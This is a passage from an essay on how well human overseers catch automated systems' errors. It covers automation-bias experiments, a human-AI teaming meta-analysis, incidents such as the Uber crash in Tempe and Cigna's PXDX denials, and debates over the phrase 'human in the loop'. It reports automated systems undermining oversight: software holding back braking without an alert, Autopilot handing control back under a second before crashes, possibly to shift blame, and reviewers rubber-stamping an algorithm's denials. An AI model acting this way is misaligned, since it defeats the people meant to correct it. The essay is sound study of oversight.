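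Over the whole session, the students with the aid did better than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events the aid mishandled. The abstract of the 1999 article says that the people without automation outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events the aid mishandled. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the overall advantage would disappear once the aid failed on roughly 20% of events, rather than the actual 12%. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably trust such an aid less. The totals also give a missed map marker the same weight as any other mistake, whereas in a cockpit or a hospital, five extra routine successes may not make up for one missed emergency.

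The students thought the aid announced events about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much, so blind faith does not adequately explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid let them shift responsibility to it made more errors of both kinds. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of such studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did here. It reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

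Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system gave a false engine fire alert. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

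Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. Reviewers who are asked whether they checked everything may therefore give an honest but wrong answer.

The same researchers tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this by looking back through the data, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots in a simulator don't risk losing a licence or going to prison, so the experiment can't settle whether real liability makes an overseer more careful.

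The twelve failures also came about every five or six minutes, whereas a power-station operator might wait years for one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that pattern continues as failures become rarer, laboratory results may underestimate how often operators would err in a real disaster, but experiments can't run long enough to test this.

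### Friend or enemy

Students in simulator experiments may not resemble the people who will work with military AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

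In most rounds, people received a recommendation after answering and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the source of the recommendation as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, when the adviser was an AI, people least familiar with AI changed their answers in 19% of cases, those with moderate familiarity in up to 29%, and the most familiar in 22%. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People who had done well in the practice rounds changed their answers less often. The pattern fits the theory, but their statistical models explain very little of the variation in who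 changed an answer.

Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, since someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an extensively tested system. In this survey, the "extensively tested" algorithm was right no more often than the one still in testing, but respondents could not have known that. The switching rates therefore show how willing people are to rely on AI, but they are weak evidence of whether people can catch its errors.

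Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the survey group in 9.0%, counting trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

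Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft in practice, getting 77% right while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets also did the task three years after the public did, when people had more experience of AI. Adjusting for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation, but comparing two existing groups cannot isolate the effect of education or training.

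They also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may rest on a miscount, so it is uncertain evidence that training does nothing to make people accept good advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of anyone's first answers, however skilled they are, which should leave roughly 800 trials for the public and 260 for the cadets. They report 1,592 and 516, about as many as if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. If they did, many of the people who "rejected" right advice had already answered correctly.

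The cadets' recommendations were labelled as an AI's, but no current model produced them. Anthropic's test used actual coding agents, which made it closer to real work, and the result was far worse, with few testers refusing the dangerous command. One difference that may matter is that each cadet had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation, whereas the testers saw the proposed command first and had no answer of their own to compare it with. The tasks differ in too many other ways to show that the order was responsible, but an organisation could easily test this by having some of its reviewers record a judgment before they see the program's.

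The cadet experiment can't measure omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Participants received a recommendation every time they could change an answer, so they couldn't make this kind of error.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A reviewer can miss many errors and still be worth having if she corrects more than she introduces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

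They express the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If test scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
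| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be zero, though it differs significantly from the loss in decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing lets a person supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person made the final choice, much as people do when they approve a program's recommendations.

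One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite shows that the result can reverse when the task changes, even with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. So for every 100 hotel reviews, people must have changed four more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, while for every 100 birds they corrected 17 more than they got wrong by changing them. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

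An organisation has the strongest reason to automate a decision when the program outperforms its staff, but in those cases a person with the last word tended to make the results worse than the program's alone. Programs have improved a great deal since 2023, so more decisions probably now fall into this category. People still improved more over working unaided when the AI was better than they were, so the meta-analysis does not support Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

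Explanations and confidence scores, which the EDPS checklist recommends for reviewers' screens, made no significant difference on average. That average covers different tasks, interfaces and people, from doctors to online workers, so some explanations could still help some reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues would prefer that researchers instead divide the work, giving the AI only the parts it does clearly better. Only three of the experiments fixed such a division beforehand, which is too few to tell whether it helps.

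The experiments measured accuracy, error and quality, but people may want a human involved for other reasons. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Someone refused a loan may want a person to hear their side, and a court may want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the program. These experiments cannot measure the value of a hearing, but they can estimate how much accuracy is lost by involving a person. In the hotel-review task, giving a person the last word resulted in four fewer correct answers per hundred.

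## Investigations of deployed systems: what the people in these positions did

When a deployed system fails, investigators have to reconstruct what the operator knew, how long she had, and whether she could have changed the result. The records vary a lot in quality. One case below has a timeline in hundredths of a second, and another rests mostly on one man's memory.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new missile-warning satellites. The computer indicated that a missile had left the United States, then four more. Petrov's part in the loop was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, who would inform the country's leaders. He had no weapon to fire himself. He reported the warning as a false alarm.

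He described his reasoning to David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999. He thought an American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The ground radars had not confirmed a launch, though missiles would have needed some minutes to rise above their horizon. He made up his mind within about five minutes. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had never been absolutely sure. (Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.)

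Petrov expected a nuclear war to start with more than five missiles, which gave him a reason, independent of the computer, to doubt its warning. The same expectation would have misled him if the United States really had begun with five.

The Soviet government published no investigation. The story depends on interviews that Petrov gave years later and on the memoirs of General Yuri Votintsev, his former commander, who made the incident public in the 1990s. It is even less certain what Petrov's report prevented. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither country would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. If so, Petrov's superiors would have made other checks on a wrong report from him, but they would have had only minutes to do so.

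### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and could fire automatically, but that day Captain Will Rogers gave the order to fire. The missiles therefore had a human in the loop by Human Rights Watch's later definition.

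Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US military, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's accounts. According to the tapes, the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The crew had told Rogers that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

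One sailor had briefly picked up a military code, perhaps from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. Others then interpreted what they saw to fit that code, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the computer showed the aircraft's movements correctly and the people believed something different.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The radar had, but to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report but wanted designers to improve the displays. Rogers had full power to stop the attack, but he approved it in the mistaken belief that the aircraft was a fighter.

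During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence crews had less time and relied more on the computer. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the jet had not responded to the electronic signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself.

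The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another unit. They were free to hold fire, but they had little reason to doubt the symbol on the screen, which indicated a missile heading towards them.

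On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the software had reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness but did not order them to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired once they were ready, though the officer may have believed the decision to fire was still to be made.

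The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Those habits suited a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. (The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons came seven years later.)

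### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself along a mapped route. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which puts her on the loop in policy terms. The timeline below comes from the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

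| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will enter the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
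| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was going. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely, not merely to reduce the impact.

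The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. This is slightly low, because the board appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. A car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed. By the board's own distances, an operator could have waited about 2.6 to 4.2 seconds before braking fully and still have stopped in time.

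*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in this situation. It was not reasonable to expect a response to the car's alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact, because practised subjects in the tracking experiments took about that long just to react. But the job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and someone doing that would have had several seconds to respond. The difficulty, as for Bainbridge's plant operators, was to keep watching, on a route that Vasquez had completed 73 times in self-driving mode.

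She did respond to an alert about nineteen minutes before the crash. The car signaled that it was handing back control, and three seconds later she took over. That handover was planned and no one was in the road, so it is weak evidence about emergencies, but it suggests that an earlier alert might have helped. The Volvo had a factory-fitted system that could have given one. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, it warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Its automatic braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber switched the system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

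Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule.

Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's cars carried a second operator, who made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for the notes and removed the second operator, which let it run more cars. The driver now had more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching.

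The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

If a doctor who reviews insurance claims has only a second for each one, it is because somebody arranged the work that way, not because of an emergency like a pedestrian in the road.

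In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, a large American health insurer. An algorithm checks whether a test or treatment is on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. If it is not, a company doctor signs a denial. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer can reject a claim for medical reasons, and regulators told ProPublica they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and apply medical expertise.

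Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. At two minutes each, these would have taken about 4,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for a dozen doctors. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

These doctors had medical training, and a denial needed their signature, so in principle they could protect patients. But former employees said the doctors did not see patient records, so they could judge only the algorithm's result. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

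Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and that the reviews took place after patients had received care. It declined to give further details. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members later sued over the system, and the company replied that it used technology to verify the coding of standard, low-cost procedures.

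The system may well speed up payment when the codes match, but that does not explain what a doctor examines in 1.2 seconds when the codes do not match. Cigna is right that denying a claim does not deny treatment, but the patient is still billed for it.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was billed $350 after Cigna decided that his vitamin D test was unnecessary, although it had found a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, but he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistaken denials would never reach anyone with time to read the file.

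### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez's face was on camera and a doctor's name was on the denial letter, but the people who set the braking rules or designed PXDX were much less visible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system they only partly controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

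Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for some water levels, and operators relying on a misleading indirect reading shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks. Newspapers reported "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not those of the designers or managers.

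Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but argues that the public held them more responsible than their control over the system justified.

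She does not expect this to happen every time. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display suggested that they had not received the dose. The technicians had no way to know about the overdoses, and by the time the press reported the story, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry.

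Elish also discussed the Tempe crash, but before the NTSB's final report and the end of the criminal case. That case went much as one would expect from the idea. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver, Vasquez, were possible. A county attorney who reviewed the evidence found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). She wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported.

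Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Prosecutors charged nobody for removing the second operator, suppressing the brakes or leaving the camera recordings unwatched.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) notes that Uber announced in 2020 that it would sell its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion, though the crash may not have been the reason.

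In other respects Tempe fits the idea less well. Vasquez had real control over the outcome, since the steering and brakes worked and an attentive driver would have had time to use them. She was also doing something her employer had expressly forbidden. The NTSB criticised Uber at length rather than protecting the technology's reputation, and Uber afterwards changed the software, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and put the second operator back.

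So the moral crumple zone describes how the courts dealt with the crash better than it describes how investigators explained it. Even if Vasquez was guilty of watching television at the wheel, she was the only person punished for a crash that several people's decisions made more likely.

The Vincennes case is another partial fit. Fogarty's report cleared the equipment and faulted the people, but those people controlled the decision to fire, and the government punished none of them. The Cigna doctors do not fit at all, because most of the criticism fell on the company. Their signatures had earlier helped the company by making an algorithm's output look like a medical judgment.

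Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log. He said they gave him no reward because they would then have had to punish the people responsible for the faulty warning system. If that is right, an operator can be inconvenient to an organisation even when he protects it from a system's error.

### What never reaches an investigator

We know about Petrov because the false alarm could have started a nuclear war. An officer who correctly dismisses a minor alarm leaves, at most, a line in a logbook. Nearly all the other well-known cases came to light because somebody died or complained, so they make people in these positions look worse than they usually are, by an unknown amount.

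Crash records leave out interventions that prevent a crash entirely. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber logged 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode. In one of them, an operator took the wheel to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If the operator had also missed the parked car, the intervention would not have appeared among the crashes.

Failures of attention are just as easy to miss when they cause no harm. Vasquez's longest look away from the road that night lasted 26.5 seconds. It happened on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier, and nobody would have known about it if the second lap had also been uneventful. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Judging how well the operators did their job would require knowing how often the cars needed help on those trips and how often the operators provided it.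 Watching a random sample of the camera recordings could have supplied part of the answer.

The Patriot figures have a similar gap. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 aircraft sorties and 60 Patriot units, which could have given the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Two shootdowns is a tiny fraction of that, but we can learn very little from that fraction about how well crews catch the software's mistakes. In most of those encounters, the software presumably raised no alarm and the crew had nothing to decide.

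ProPublica could not establish how many claims PXDX approved, and nobody outside Cigna can say how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If the listed tests were unnecessary for most of these patients, a careful doctor would have denied most of the same claims. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is strong evidence that the doctors were not reviewing the files, but someone would have to read a random sample of them to find out what a review would have changed.

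## Studies of the phrase itself: where its meanings conflict

"Human in the loop" could describe both Rafaela Vasquez, who could take the wheel of the Uber car at any moment, and Cigna's doctors, who had to sign each denial. Several scholars have studied the phrase, and most think it causes confusion, though they disagree about what to do about it.

### Part of the machine or in charge of it

Anderson and Fort studied the phrase after hearing AI developers and their industrial partners use it rather indiscriminately. They found ten meanings of "human in the loop", four of "on the loop" and eight of "out of the loop". A human in the loop could be a component that engineers hope to replace, a trainee in a simulation, someone who trains an algorithm, or anyone involved with a computer in any way.

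*Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), an essay from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, gives a simpler history. According to the essay, "in the loop" originally meant a person who could halt the system, and policymakers later used "on the loop" to move people further away. This history does not fit well with the documents that Anderson and Fort found. Engineers in the 1950s mostly used "in the loop" to describe a person as a component. The earliest use of "on the loop" they found, from 2000, concerns devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, and Anderson and Fort think the "on" came from "hands-on".

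The idea of a person watching over the machine is just as old, though. In 1954, Birmingham and Taylor wanted mechanical parts to replace the operator wherever feasible. But if safety required someone to monitor the machine anyway, they were willing to give that person any job a human did more efficiently than a mechanical part.

Anderson and Fort see a contradiction between these two roles. Engineers who treat a person as a component keep looking for ways to remove her, while ethicists who treat her as an overseer try to work out how she should relate to the machine. "If we succeed in removing ourselves," they ask, "then why do we need an ethics?" The contradiction is weaker than they suggest, because an autopilot can take over a pilot's steering and leave her in command. The roles do conflict when one job serves both purposes, as when a company employs a reviewer as a safeguard and uses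 her record of approvals to argue that it no longer needs her.

The proposed IGP scale rates people by how much they take part in the community that makes a technology. It scores each of three qualities from 1 to 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inclusion** | Anyone could replace her | She has experience of several activities | Developers build the technology around her own skills and life |
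| **Guidance** | The system merely registers her use of it | Developers act on her suggestions | She helps to design complex parts |
| **Persistence** | She contributes to one phase | She contributes until the project meets its goals | Her contribution carries over into other projects |

A person who labels training data for small payments scores between 111 and 113. So does a "sitter" in a self-driving car, who can press a red button to stop the car but has little other control over it. Anderson and Fort think this low score shows how little command the sitter really has.

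Anderson and Fort are right that a stop button gives a person no say in how the car behaves. But their scale does not measure who can brake when the car approaches a pedestrian, which the pedestrian would want to know. Only the sitter can brake then, and the engineer with a score of 333 may be at home. The numbers are also rough. The article rates the developers of self-driving cars at 333 in one paragraph and between 222 and 233 in the next, which may be an editing slip. Anderson and Fort say that the thinking behind a rating matters more than the exact figures.

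### One decision, nine possible jobs

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop as a person involved in one particular decision that an algorithm also helps to make. They think lawmakers use this definition without stating it. The person does not have to be effective, so a clerk who approves everything unread still qualifies, as do many people whom other writers would describe as "on the loop".

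After using this definition to survey the law, they call it misleading. They illustrate this with a lift. If the task is moving the lift between floors, no human has been in the loop since buildings stopped employing lift operators. If the task includes calling the lift and choosing a floor, every passenger is in the loop. A law requiring "a human in the loop" for lifts would therefore either bring back the operators or change nothing.

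The definition also draws attention away from the people who shaped the decision earlier. For a self-driving lorry, they include the engineers who set its risk tolerance, the employer who makes drivers use it, and the city officials who decide where to put cycle lanes. A regulator who considers only the person in the cab may overlook more effective rules for the others.

Crootof and colleagues describe a common mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers assume that pairing a person with a machine will combine the machine's skill at repetition with the person's skill at handling unusual situations. For example, a car might drive itself along the motorway and hand over to the driver when there is strange debris ahead. But the handover itself can be dangerous. American regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's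 Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash, when the driver could do very little. Crootof and colleagues suggest that Tesla may have wanted the driver to take the blame. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since the software might also switch off just before a crash because it can no longer handle the situation.

They would have lawmakers begin by saying what the person is for, and they list nine possibilities:

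- **Corrective:** she catches errors, adjusts for unusual situations or counters bias.
- **Resilience:** she provides a backup or stops the system in an emergency.
- **Justificatory:** she gives reasons for the decision, which makes it more legitimate.
- **Dignitary:** she protects the dignity of the people it affects.
- **Accountability:** she bears the liability or the criticism.
- **Stand-in:** she serves as proof that somebody has done something, or stands in for other people and human values.
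- **Friction:** she slows the process down.
- **"Warm body":** her presence preserves a human job.
- **Interface:** she connects the system with its users.

The roles given to a human in the loop call for different people and working conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs information and time, while someone who absorbs liability may need only to have their name on a form. Someone who is there to add friction is useful because they slow the process down, which could be disastrous in an emergency. An employer who gives one person conflicting roles should decide which matters more before an emergency occurs.

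DiNapoli takes the list as evidence against the phrase. He argues that if the phrase covers a warm body as well as somebody who corrects errors, it is little use for governing anything. Crootof and colleagues keep the phrase but want the law to name the human's role, then regulate the people and the machine together, as it does with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They started with different views on automation. One of them jokingly calls another's views techno-utopian and is called a "progress-hating monster" in return. Their agreement that the role must be specified therefore does not depend on a shared view of automation.

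### The person as an oracle

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to make the differences precise with computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can compute in principle. They treat the person as the oracle in an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, send a query to an outside source (the oracle), and continue with the answer. The theory doesn't specify how the oracle finds its answers.

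If T is the program and f is the set of answers a particular person would give to every possible question, the program and the person together are Tᶠ. If someone with answers g replaces that person, the system becomes Tᵍ. We can then ask how much the output could change as a result.

Chiodo and colleagues count only "real" queries. A query is real if the program can go different ways depending on the answer, and at least two different outputs are still possible. The person may also stop the machine, but stopping it without an output does not count as one of the two. They distinguish three arrangements:

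- **Trivial monitoring:** the program asks no real queries. Its result is the same whoever is watching, unless she stops it. In mathematical terms, the program computes a total function, one that has an output for every input.
- **Endpoint action:** the program asks exactly one real query, and the person's answer is the final output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction:** the program asks more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can go on working with each answer.

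Their everyday example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, it proposes one route, which the driver takes or ignores. In endpoint action, it offers the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable routes, and she chooses one. In involved interaction, she tells it that she wants to visit her sister, and it asks when and with whom and may recommend the train.

One consequence of this definition conflicts with the usual policy terms. Suppose an officer must approve every strike but can only answer yes or no. The program has already chosen the target, and if she says no, it produces no output, so under the definition she makes no real contribution to the computation. This puts her in the same mathematical class as a supervisor with a stop button, although policy writers would say the officer is in the loop and the supervisor is on it.

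"Trivial" describes the computation, and the stakes can still be high. If the captain of the *Vincennes* had refused to fire, 290 people would have been saved. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a person who can only block an output may have a crucial safety role.

The mathematics also doesn't determine where the system ends. The paper classes Vasquez's job as trivial monitoring because she could take over from the software but not otherwise change its plans. But a driver who takes over can steer around a pedestrian, which is a different outcome from just stopping the software. Her steering changes the system's path if the system is the car, but happens outside the system if it is only the software. The analyst has to choose between these definitions, just as Crootof and colleagues' legislator has to decide what counts as operating a lift.

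Two programs with the same computational power can require very different amounts of work from a person. One could ask her twenty yes-or-no questions that its designers fixed in advance, while the other could ask her to pick from a single list of all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of answers. A program could also ask her a pointless question, such as the sum of 1 and 1, which it could work out itself. An auditor who only counted queries might still judge that program favorably.

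For this reason Chiodo and colleagues combine their three types with a list of what can go wrong in the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person or the outside circumstances. They apply it to the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019, where the alarm system relied on people to confirm a fire, although it was not an AI. The system sent a short message without an exact location to an employee who was working unsupervised on his third day. A guard who went to check climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection. Chiodo and colleagues class this as endpoint action, which in their scheme gives people more influence than trivial monitoring, but the employee lacked the training and information to use that influence.

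They want the law to require at least endpoint action where the stakes are high, and preferably involved interaction. They say this has an unavoidable drawback, because the more a person and a program influence each other, the harder it becomes to explain who caused the result and to assign responsibility. They treat predicting an outcome as equivalent to explaining it afterwards, and more queries create more possible paths, which makes the outcome less predictable.

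That last step is doubtful, because a chess game is unpredictable, yet its written record shows who made every move. They reply that a log may still not show which contribution mattered, since each answer changes the next question. Likewise, a chess record does not show which move lost the game. Their trade-off is a plausible tendency, but they have not proved it unavoidable.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that when nobody can trace the cause of an AI failure, courts might divide liability as British asbestos law has done, rather than blame the overseer alone. In 2006 the House of Lords considered the cases of workers who had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could know whose fibres had caused the disease, so an employer responsible for 30% of a worker's exposure had to pay 30% of the damages. Dividing liability for AI failures this way seems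 fairer, but courts have no obvious way to measure a clerk's share of influence over a program, as they can measure asbestos exposure in years.

### The case for dropping the phrase

Joseph Chapa is a US Air Force officer with a doctorate in philosophy who has flown Predator drones, according to Orbitworks' *Joseph O Chapa*. In a 2024 article that DiNapoli cites, *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"*, Chapa described an imaginary swarm of autonomous drones and argued that one could call it an in-the-loop, on-the-loop or out-of-the-loop system.

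Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) makes a similar case with AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot selects a target and fires, and the missile then homes in with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to attack but not for steering the missile.

Providence also objects that the phrase puts the machine first. Asking where a person stands in relation to the loop assumes that the machine already has a task and the person must fit around it. According to the article, planners in war should define the human task first and then ask where a machine could help.

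The Providence article reports that defence officials have promised at many events that American policy will always keep a human in the loop. The United States has no such policy except for nuclear weapons. War Room (2026), from the US Army War College, makes the same mistake. It quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defence, as saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." It then says that current policy keeps a human in the loop for lethal decisions. But a commander can be responsible for an attack without approving each target.

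DiNapoli adds that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person does, so an operator counts as in the loop whether "awake or asleep at the switch". His example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. A former operator said a person just presses a button to authorise the weapon to track and destroy the incoming projectile. The person does give approval, but has so little time that some writers consider such operators out of the loop.

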